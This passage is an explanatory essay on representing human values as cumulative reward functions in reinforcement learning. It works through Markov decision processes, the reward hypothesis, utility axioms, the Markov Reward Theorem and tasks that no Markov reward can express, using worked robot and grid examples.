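# Representing human values as cumulative reward functions over future states

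## Rewards, returns and what it means to encode a value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. Its designers express the goal through a number, the reward, which the agent receives after each action. The agent's task is to make the sum of its rewards over time as large as possible, on average. Representing a human value this way requires a rule for assigning rewards so that a larger sum always means more of what the person cares about.

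In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) trace the idea of choosing by expected benefit to Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that a person facing a gamble maximizes average utility rather than average winnings. Reinforcement learning also assumes that the worth of a course of events is the sum of the rewards collected along the way. Whether happiness, fairness or a kept promise can be represented this way depends on exact definitions, which are easiest to see in an example.

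### A robot with a battery

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The only two states are high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go and recharge.

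Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as symbols, so the numbers here are chosen for easy arithmetic. A successful search brings two cans and a reward of 2, waiting brings 1, and recharging brings 0. A search starting with a high battery always succeeds, and half the time it leaves the battery low. A search starting with a low battery succeeds half the time, in which case the battery stays low. Otherwise the battery runs out, someone rescues and recharges the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching on a low battery therefore earns ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5 on average.

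A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot searches twice, recharges and searches again, the return is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 2, or about 5.26.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. Since chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, so we compare policies by their expected return. The value function V gives a policy's expected return from each starting state. "Value" here is a purely technical term. V obeys a recursion in which the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state.

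Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low":

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]
V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

Putting the second line into the first gives V(high) = 2 + 0.855 V(high), so V(high) is about 13.79. Now take "always search":

V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]
V(low) = −0.5 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]

The brackets are identical, so the two values differ by exactly 2.5, and solving gives V(high) = 8.75. A robot that always waits collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which sums to 10. Starting from a full battery, the policy that recharges therefore has the highest return, followed by always waiting and then the reckless policy.

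### Discounted sum, episodic total, long-run average

That order depends on the discount factor, γ, as well as the rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that γ keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end and gives earlier rewards more weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The discount factor can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues at each step. A 10% chance of stopping corresponds to γ = 0.9 and gives the agent about ten steps on average.

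Some tasks have a natural end, like a game of chess or a trip through a maze, and for these episodic tasks the plain total will do. For a task that goes on indefinitely, designers can also use the average reward per step in the long run. The three robots compare as follows, each starting with a full battery:

| Policy | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.5 | Total over ten steps | Long-run average |
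|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, recharge when low | 13.79 | 3.20 | 13.78 | 1.33 |
| Always wait | 10.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| Always search | 8.75 | 2.75 | 8.75 | 0.75 |

At γ = 0.5 the reckless robot scores higher than the idle one, because most of the trouble it causes comes too late to count for much. The two tie at 0.8. The best policy also changes. A robot that searches until its battery runs low and then waits forever scores 3.33, more than the one that recharges. These changes occur even though the rewards stay the same, so anyone who writes a human value in this form chooses both the rewards and how to add them up, and the second choice can matter as much as the first.

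### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, applies this format to every goal. Sutton proposed that people's goals and purposes can all be "well thought of" as making the cumulative sum of one "received" number, the reward, as large as possible on average.

The sentence is vaguer than it looks, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines it phrase by phrase. The paper treats goals and purposes as preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. Its formula for the cumulative sum lets the discount factor vary from step to step, so it covers discounted, episodic and average reward. "Received" could mean that the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, or that an outside observer supplies it. "Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase, and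 the paper defines it strictly, to mean that for any such preference, some reward and some discounting rank all policies in the same order as the preference.

On this reading, the hypothesis is that a suitable reward exists, even if nobody can write it down and it doesn't correspond to anything people feel. Bowling and colleagues distinguish it from the later "reward is enough" hypothesis because that one is about where intelligence comes from.

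Researchers disagree about the hypothesis. Skalse and Abate reject it in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, arguing that several natural classes of task have no such reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the assumptions that have shaped the field. Bowling and colleagues work out the exact conditions on a preference under which it holds, without affirming or refuting it. Much of the dispute depends on what it takes for a reward to encode something and how much the word "state" may cover.

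### What counts as encoding

The weakest requirement is that the reward make the right policy optimal. For a single policy that picks one definite action in each state, this can always be done by giving +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. An agent that follows the policy gets the maximum reward at every step, and each departure lowers its return by a discounted 2, which later rewards cannot make up. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the same construction with 0 and −1, and consider the problem of expressing a task "rather trivial" if expressing it means only this.

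There are small exceptions. If a robot starts fully charged and waits whenever its battery is high, its battery never runs low, so no reward can separate "wait, and recharge when low" from "wait, and search when low". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this kind, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Policies that choose at random are harder still to single out with a reward. Skalse and Abate point out that no reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

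The bigger problem with this recipe is that whoever writes the reward must already know the right action in every state, so the reward only restates that knowledge. The recipe also ranks imperfect policies badly. If rewards of +1 and −1 are used to prescribe "search when high, recharge when low", and γ stays at 0.9, that policy scores 10. "Always search", which is wrong only when the battery is low, scores 1, and "always wait", which is wrong at every step, scores −10. Rewards for cans rank "always wait" above "always search". The new rewards reverse that order, even though the same policy is best under both.

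This matters because, as Skalse and Abate argue, finding the best policy in a complex environment is usually not feasible, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid containing a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behavior, but it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

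This motivates a stricter standard, under which a reward function encodes a value only if it ranks all policies correctly. A reward function ranks one policy above another if the first has a higher expected return from the starting state. This ranking must match the person's own everywhere, including among policies nobody would choose. Reward functions leave little freedom to match it. The can-collecting robot has five state-action pairs, so its reward function consists of five numbers, which together fix the rank of every policy. Abel and colleagues observe that a reward function is unlikely to be able to place two policies at opposite ends of the ranking if they behave almost identically.

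One can also require the reward to rank trajectories correctly, so that it reflects how things turned out as well as which rule the agent followed. Abel and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty. Starting from a full battery, the robot has 129,904 possible ten-step trajectories, and the reward has to rank all of them using the same five numbers.

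Ranking trajectories correctly does not always determine how policies rank. For example, a single step on a low battery can end, from best to worst, in a successful search (2), waiting (1), recharging (0) or a breakdown (−3). If a successful search were worth 6 instead, the order of outcomes would stay the same, but searching, which risks a breakdown, would now average 1.5 and beat waiting. Each policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, so comparing policies requires some measure of how much better one trajectory is than another.

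### Future states and whole histories

All this assumed a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. The return adds up the rewards along the whole route, but it cannot capture interactions between steps, such as a dinner being worth more because of what was eaten at lunch.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the point with a fork in the road followed by a meeting point and a second fork. The same structure appears when someone eats fish or meat for lunch, returns to the office, and then eats fish or meat for dinner. This person only wants variety. After a fish lunch, the return must be higher with meat for dinner than with fish. The lunch reward is the same in both cases, so the dinner reward must be higher for meat. After a meat lunch, the same reasoning requires a higher dinner reward for fish. If being at the office is the same state after either lunch,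 no Markov reward can meet both requirements.

State augmentation solves this problem by adding a record of the past to the state. In the office example, it splits the office into two states, "at the office after fish" and "at the office after meat". Murphy notes that one can always condition on the entire past by suitably expanding the states. Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so a proper state includes whatever about the past makes a difference to the future.

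Taken to the limit, the repair leaves the reward hypothesis with almost no content. Suppose a person can assign a worth u to every history, with u = 0 for the empty history, and ranks gambles by their average worth. Bowling and colleagues show that u can be turned into rewards by making the reward at each step equal to the change in u that the step produces. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the worth of the whole history. But each reward depends on the entire history so far, and a bounded agent may be unable to compute it.

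How much augmentation enlarges the state space depends on how much of the past matters. A preference for variety at dinner takes one extra bit. A full record of the robot's last ten steps would replace two states with many thousands, and a learner that almost never sees the same state twice has little to generalize from. Engineers often keep an intermediate amount of history. Murphy describes a project in which agents in the video game Minecraft had to carry out instructions such as shearing a sheep for wool. A single image seldom shows whether the agent has done that, so the researchers trained a reward model, a learned scoring function, on short runs of frames. In principle, adding enough history to the state answers any objection that a value "is not Markov", so it is more useful to ask what history is needed and whether recording it is practical.

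### What the designer wants and what helps the agent learn

A reward can define the task, or it can serve as what Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs", which help the agent learn the task efficiently. Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should only define the task, conveying what the designer wants achieved but not how to achieve it. They would reward a chess program for winning but not for taking pieces, since it might otherwise find a way to take pieces and still lose the game.

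A reward can specify a goal well but be hard to learn from, or the reverse. A reward given only for winning a chess game states the goal perfectly but gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from. In the grid with the fire, Abel and colleagues instead built a reward from two very cautious policies that they had marked as acceptable. A standard learning algorithm found one of the two faster with this reward than with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They had expected this because the designed reward contained so much knowledge of the answer. The reward is therefore a good teaching aid, but the result is weak evidence that reward can express a wish when nobody yet knows the best way to fulfil it.

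Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob, to separate what Alice wants from which signal would get Bob to do it. Alice may know far more about the world than Bob can perceive, so a reward that makes sense to her may depend on things Bob never observes. The formalism also doesn't determine whether Bob, once trained, cares about the reward at all.

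## The conditions under which a preference can be written as a reward

Ranking policies requires a measure of how much better one trajectory is than another. Economists get this measure from people's preferences between gambles, and several researchers have extended the method to rewards. The extended method gives each trajectory a number, its utility u, such that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. It then divides each trajectory's utility into rewards for the individual steps. This works only if the preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms.

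### Four axioms and a utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published four axioms for utilities in 1947. The axioms apply to lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes such as going to a concert, seeing a film or spending an evening at home.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, Maria either prefers one or is indifferent between them. She would violate this condition if she found the concert and the film impossible to compare, as some people find justice and mercy.

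Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If a person likes a concert at least as much as a film, and the film at least as much as staying at home, she must like the concert at least as much as staying at home.

The independence axiom requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Suppose Maria prefers the concert to the film. A friend offers to toss a coin, and she will stay at home if it lands tails. She must still prefer "concert on heads" to "film on heads", however the coin is weighted, as long as heads is possible, because tails has the same result either way. Someone who cares about sharing a benefit fairly may reject this axiom.

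Continuity requires that if the film ranks between the concert and staying at home, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the film. An outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable breaks this axiom. Without continuity, a list of utilities in strict order of priority may have to replace the single number, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

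Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents it, meaning that one lottery is preferred to another exactly when its average utility is higher. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

The break-even points also give the utilities. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery and one step to take. The best outcome, a successful search, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, a breakdown, gets 0. The robot's owner is then asked what chance of success would make a gamble between these two exactly as good as waiting, and the same for recharging. If the answers are 80% and 60%, waiting has a utility of 0.8 and recharging 0.6. Searching succeeds half the time, so its utility is 0.5, the lowest of the three actions. Multiplying these utilities by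 5 and subtracting 3 gives the rewards of the previous section: 2 for a successful search, 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and −3 for a breakdown.

### A reward that needs the whole past

When the outcomes are whole histories, the four axioms supply the utilities needed for the history-dependent reward described earlier. Call one observation together with the action that follows it a transition, t. The reward for t after a history h is the change in utility:

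r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Suppose that, for the person who wants variety at dinner, a day with two different meals has a utility of 1, and a day with the same meal twice or only lunch so far has a utility of 0. Fish for dinner then earns a reward of 1 after a meat lunch and 0 after a fish lunch.

Memory is again the problem, because the four axioms allow each history a utility unrelated to the others. An agent with ten possible transitions at each step has ten billion possible ten-step histories. Even an outside observer who assigned the rewards would have to remember the agent's whole history.

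Language models partly avoid this problem because their state can include all the text so far. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction to split a score for a whole text into differences between one step and the next. The split works if no two partial texts share a state.

In other settings, a designer can look for a shorter record. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory a designer must add to the state when a task has a fixed length. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and if both conditions still hold after any further step the histories share.

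### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward needs no such record, since it depends on the current transition alone. To find out which preferences allow one, Bowling and colleagues start from the fact that a preference between lotteries can express the size of a difference. Suppose someone prefers A to B by α times as much as C to D. In utilities, this means

u(A) − u(B) = α × [u(C) − u(D)]

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + α gives

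1/(1+α) × u(A) + α/(1+α) × u(D) = 1/(1+α) × u(B) + α/(1+α) × u(C)

The weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the average utility of a lottery. The equation therefore means that the person is indifferent between the two lotteries, and we can check this without assigning numbers to the outcomes.

Now take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same transition t in front of both. Bowling and colleagues require the difference between them to shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. Written as an indifference (~) between lotteries, this is their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference:

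1/(1+γ(t)) (t followed by A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t followed by B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ(t) is 1. The person then compares two lotteries, one with equal chances of "t, then A" and B, and the other with equal chances of "t, then B" and A. A, B and t each have a 50% chance of occurring in both lotteries. The only difference is whether t delays A or B, and the axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the two.

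Their Markov Reward Theorem states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The proof is short. Define r(t) as the utility of t alone, and apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. Multiplying the resulting equation by 1 + γ(t) leaves exactly this formula. In the other direction, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom.

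A small example shows the theorem at work. Let there be two transitions, a and b, with r(a) = 1, r(b) = 0 and γ = 0.5 for both. The histories of two steps then have these utilities:

u(a, a) = 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
u(a, b) = 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
u(b, a) = 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
u(b, b) = 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

With γ = 0.5, the weights in the axiom are 2/3 and 1/3. If a comes first and the two futures are a and b, the left-hand lottery has an average utility of 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1, and the right-hand one has 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1. If b comes first, both averages are 1/3. The person is indifferent in both cases, as the axiom requires.

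One can also work backward from preferences to rewards. Here u(a) is 1 and u(a, a) is 1.5, so the second a added half as much as the first, and γ(a) must be 0.5. Repeating b doesn't reveal γ(b), because b's reward is zero, but comparing u(b, a) with u(a) gives γ(b) = 0.5. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds r and γ by sorting short histories and searching for break-even points. The work required grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions.

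The preference for variety at dinner fails the fifth axiom. What the person ate for lunch reverses which of the two dinners they prefer, but multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink the difference in value between the dinners.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the reward hypothesis as stated, but disputes how much goal-directed behavior the hypothesis covers. The paper treats surviving until it can replicate as an organism's terminal goal, and aims such as regulating temperature as instrumental to that goal. It argues that the open-ended evolution this survival sustains is a different kind of goal-directed behavior from pursuing a fixed objective.

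### Discounts that vary from step to step

The theorem lets the discount depend on the transition, while most of reinforcement learning uses a single γ. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows what the single γ leaves out. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can never climb back up. The other utilities are:

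| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Start on the middle path and jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| Take one step along the middle path, then jump | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| Take one step along the high path, then jump down twice | 60 |

With a fixed γ, the second row requires a reward of 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path, and the last row requires 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path. The middle reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying on the middle path forever therefore scores higher than staying on the high path, even though the agent's utility is 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path. At γ = 0.9, the scores are −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path.

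A varying discount removes the contradiction. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 per step on the high path, the last plan is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on the high path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 do the same for the middle path.

Pitis regards these preferences as rational because they satisfy the four classical axioms and three more. If two policies lead to identical behavior, the agent must be indifferent between them. It must rank plans the same way just before and just after taking an action. And as the agent follows one policy for longer before switching to another, the utility must approach that of following the first policy forever. The axioms apply to pairs of a starting state and a policy, because a trajectory alone doesn't show what the agent would have done had things gone differently.

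Under these axioms the "discount" can exceed 1. Suppose the agent trips half the time it tries to stay on the high path, and when it trips, it slides to the middle path and then jumps down. With a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, the utility U of trying to stay satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80), which gives 182.5. The sum stays finite because the agent is certain to trip eventually. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by capping γ(t) at 1.

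A designer can still fix γ at any value below 1 and preserve the optimal policy. For each such γ, Pitis constructs a unique reward function that keeps this policy optimal and its utility exactly the same. The ranking of inferior policies may change, as in the cliff example, so this meets only the weaker of the previous section's standards for encoding a value.

### Weaker and stronger conditions

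Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar formula from an axiom that is easier to grasp. The axiom, called memorylessness, says that adding the same past to two futures never changes which is better. Together with the four classical axioms, it implies that each transition has a reward and a positive multiplier m(t) that scales all later rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that their own fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) is allowed to exceed 1.

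Oddly, the multiplier can make a meal worse overall even when both courses are better. Suppose a rich starter is worth 2 but dulls the palate, so that the rest of the meal counts for only a tenth, while a plain starter is worth 1 and doesn't dull the palate. The main course is worth either 5 or 3. The rich starter with the better main course scores 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, while the plain starter with the worse main course scores 1 + 3 = 4.

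Additivity, a stronger axiom, rules this out. It means roughly that one can improve each part of a trajectory regardless of the other parts. All the multipliers then equal 1, and the utility is a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness is stronger still, and under it only the first and last states matter. The utility is then the difference between the values of those two states under a function φ, the potential, which gives each state a number. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that path-obliviousness suits chess and tennis but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine.

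| Added to the four axioms | Utility of a history | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number | One number per history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × utility of the rest, with m(t) above 0 | Two numbers per transition |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t) × utility of the rest, with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | Two numbers per transition |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ | r(t) + γ × utility of the rest | One number per transition, and γ |
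| Additivity | Sum of the rewards | One number per transition |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | One number per state |

Each condition makes the designer's work easier by excluding more preferences. Using the usual discounted sum, with the same discount factor γ at every step, already makes a strong assumption about what people want.

### From histories to policies

These utilities all belong to finite histories, but a policy may run forever. Bowling and colleagues assume that a person prefers one policy to another if, from some step onward, she always prefers the histories the first has produced so far. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns 5 at the first step and 1 at each later step, while another earns 2 at every step. Both have earned 8 after four steps, and the second is ahead from then on, so she prefers the second.

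Some pairs of policies are impossible to compare, even though the person can compare any two lotteries over finite histories. For example, if the running total alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 under one policy and 0, 1, 0, 1 under the other, neither policy ever stays ahead. The assumption also makes policies equal if they differ only in states the agent never reaches, so Bowling and colleagues don't count a wish to rank one such policy above another as a goal.

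*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that a preference can be complete and transitive and still have no optimal policy. Adding a consistency condition guarantees an optimal policy that never chooses at random.

Independence also conflicts with the many learning algorithms that add a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. The bonus makes a random policy worth more than the average value of its actions, which independence forbids. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence to chance events in the environment but not to the agent's own choices. Whether to include the bonus then depends on whether the designer wants the agent to value having a choice.

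### When the designer sees more than the agent

So far we have assumed that the person with the preferences and the agent observe the same things. But an office manager may know that a can the robot picked up was still full, even though the robot's camera cannot detect this. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the five axioms to histories of the designer's observations, which here are the manager's. The reward is then Markov from the manager's point of view, even if the robot could never determine it.

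The designer also applies the discount, so the agent only adds up the rewards it receives. If γ is 0.5, an event worth 1 gives the agent a reward of 0.25 when it happens at the third step. The designer's observations may include a record of past events, such as a switch that flips when the agent has finished part of a task. Some goals that violate the fifth axiom when defined over the agent's own observations satisfy it once the designer keeps such a record.

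### What a reward of 7 means

If rewards come from preferences in this way, a reward has no meaning without the preference behind it. Abel and Ho (2026) argue this in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, where they compare reward to the grammar of a language and preference to its meaning. They argue that a reward of 7, for example, matters only for how it helps to order behavior. In the example of a and b, doubling both rewards doubles every utility and changes no preference.

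The zero is less arbitrary than the unit. The empty history has a utility of 0, so r(b) = 0 means that the person is indifferent between b and nothing happening. Adding 1 to both rewards would mean that the person prefers b to nothing happening, which is a different preference. This is why the rewards in the Markov Reward Theorem are unique except for their unit.

Two goals with the same meaning can still differ in how useful they are. Abel and Ho give the example of "eat out less" and "cook at home more". The second is easier to plan for, because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. For the same reason they treat Markov reward as one language for goals among many, and compare it with others according to what each can express and how easy it is to compute with:

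| Goal language | What it asks for | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A high expected sum of rewards | Baseline |
| Average reward | A high reward per step in the long run | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive | A good return without too much variation | Greater |
| Distributional | A high expected return, learned by tracking all possible returns | Same |
| Constrained | A high return within limits on other quantities | Greater |
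| Lexicographic | Several returns in strict order of priority | Greater |
| Satisficing | A result that is good enough | Greater |
| Blackwell optimal | A policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 | Greater |
| First-order logic | A state that meets a stated condition | Same |
| Temporal logic | Events in a stated order | Greater |
| Reward programs | A high score from a program that reads the agent's experience | Greater |

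The baseline seems to be the textbook version with a fixed discount. Bowling and colleagues' formula already covers average reward, which the table lists as more expressive.

### People who break the axioms

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people often violate the classical axioms. People's preferences can also be inconsistent over time. Bowling and colleagues describe someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, after 100 days, takes the $100 instead of waiting another day. No discount between 0 and 1 reproduces this switch, because delaying both options by the same 100 days can shrink the difference between them but cannot reverse it.

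Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from how someone behaves when pursuing it. A person may have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. Their theorem covers only goals that people can express rationally, so their reply depends on human goals being of this kind. A 2002 review found little empirical support for discounted utility as a description of human behavior, and Pitis similarly attributes such violations to the limits of human reasoning.

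Experiments can test whether people regard their violations as errors. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid participants to report which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries and let them reconsider any choices that conflicted with those axioms. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit, as the reply would predict.

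Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and found less support for the axioms. Among the violations that could be clearly interpreted from participants' answers, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The researchers could clearly classify almost half of the participants. Of these, 24% maximized expected utility, another 24% did so with occasional mistakes, and 52% rejected the axioms as a standard for their choices. A 2026 version of the paper suggests that expected utility may not be an adequate standard of rationality.

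Both experiments tested choices between lotteries, so their results bear on the classical axioms but not on the fifth. The results also mean that whether the reply works depends on the person. If someone would correct a violation on reflection, a reward function can represent the corrected goal, but if they stand by the violation, correcting it would replace their goal with a different one.

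## A robot told to keep going in one direction

Some instructions don't seem irrational, yet no Markov reward can express them. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that may choose to move up, down, left or right, but must then always move in that direction. The state is the robot's position, so the reward can depend on where the robot is and which way it moves, but not on which way it moved before.

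### Three kinds of task

Abel and colleagues define a task without mentioning reward, then ask whether a reward function can express it. They take the environment and the discount factor as given and consider only policies that pick one definite action in each state.

The simplest kind of task is a set of acceptable policies. On the strict reading, a reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. On a looser reading, the acceptable policies may differ in expected return, but each must have a higher one than every unacceptable policy.

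A partial order on policies allows more than two grades. A designer might call some policies great, some good and some strictly to be avoided, without comparing every pair. The policies' expected returns must then agree with each comparison she makes. A partial order on trajectories works the same way, except that the designer compares courses of events of a fixed length, and their returns must agree with her comparisons.

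Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward function can express. The task "always move the same way" is a set of four acceptable policies, one for each direction.

### Straight lines and circuits

Suppose the robot may start in any cell. If always moving up is optimal, up must be a best action in every cell. The same reasoning applies to always moving right, down or left. If all four policies are optimal, then all four actions are equally good in every cell, and a robot that zigzags earns as much reward as one that goes straight.

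No reward works under the looser reading either. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives another policy that is at least as good. So if "always up" were acceptable but not optimal, some policy that goes up in every cell but one would do at least as well. The reward would then fail, because that policy is unacceptable. More generally, two acceptable policies that differ in several states need a chain of other acceptable policies between them, each differing from the next in one state, and no such chain links "always up" to "always right".

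If the robot always starts in the same cell and never slips, its position gives some information about its past. A designer could then give a reward of 1 for moving right in the cells directly to the right of the start, do the same for the other three directions, and give 0 for everything else. Only a straight line earns the maximum. This reward still doesn't distinguish "always right" from a policy that would turn upward in cells the robot never visits, but the robot behaves identically under both.

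In a summary for a general audience, Abel and colleagues describe a task that a reward function over states can't express, even if the robot always starts in the same corner. The robot must go all the way around the grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every cell of the loop, so moving in either direction must be optimal in every cell. A robot that paces between two neighboring cells then earns as much reward as one that completes the circuit.

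### Two rooms and two cloths

The smallest example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies take a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might move back and forth between a kitchen and a bathroom, cleaning with either a red or a blue cloth. Its owner doesn't mind which cloth it uses in which room, but for hygiene it must use a different one in each.

Let γ be 0.9 and let the robot start in the kitchen. The discounted weights of its kitchen visits add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + ..., or about 5.26, and those of its bathroom visits to about 4.74. With the kitchen cloth named first, the four policies have these values:

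V(red, blue) = 5.26 × r(kitchen, red) + 4.74 × r(bathroom, blue)
V(blue, red) = 5.26 × r(kitchen, blue) + 4.74 × r(bathroom, red)
V(red, red) = 5.26 × r(kitchen, red) + 4.74 × r(bathroom, red)
V(blue, blue) = 5.26 × r(kitchen, blue) + 4.74 × r(bathroom, blue)

The first two lines add up to the same total as the last two, because each pair contains all four rewards with the same weights. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, each with value M. The unacceptable policies then also total 2M, and since neither can exceed M, both must equal M, which makes all four policies optimal. The looser reading fails too, because two policies cannot both have higher values than two others with the same total. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor, or how the robot moves between states, would not solve the problem.

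With four policies, there are fifteen possible sets of acceptable ones. For nine of them, some reward makes the acceptable policies equal and all others worse. For another four, the sets of three policies, a suitable reward exists only on the looser reading. If the owner objects only to blue in both rooms, for example, a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and the unacceptable one 0. But making those three equal would, by the same sum, make the fourth equal too. No reward works on either reading for the remaining two sets, "use different cloths" and "use the same cloth in both rooms".

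Abel and Ho restate the theorem in a stronger form, that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The chain argument confirms this for any environment with at least two states and two actions. A designer can create such a set by accepting two policies that differ in two states and rejecting all others.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) explains the failure geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state-action pair. A single reward with a single threshold can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies only if no mixture of the acceptable policies has the same visits as a mixture of the unacceptable ones. No such reward exists here, because an even mixture of the two acceptable policies and an even mixture of the two unacceptable ones both use each cloth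 half the time in each room.

Two passing marks are enough for the cloths. In Miura's solution, translated to this example, one reward gives 1 for each use of the blue cloth and must total at least 2, while another gives −1 and must total at least −8. The discounted count of blue therefore has to lie between 2 and 8:

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Discounted uses of blue | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
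| Red | Blue | 4.74 | Yes |
| Blue | Red | 5.26 | Yes |
| Red | Red | 0 | No |
| Blue | Blue | 10 | No |

The limits are less reliable if the robot may choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its cloth at every visit averages 5 and passes, although it often carries the same cloth from one room to the next. The method also no longer expresses the goal as a single sum, as the reward hypothesis requires, and Bowling and colleagues note that the added expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

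In the other two-state example from Abel and colleagues, mentioned earlier, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one just in what it does in a state the agent never reaches. Even several rewards with separate passing marks cannot distinguish these two policies.

### A program that looks for a reward

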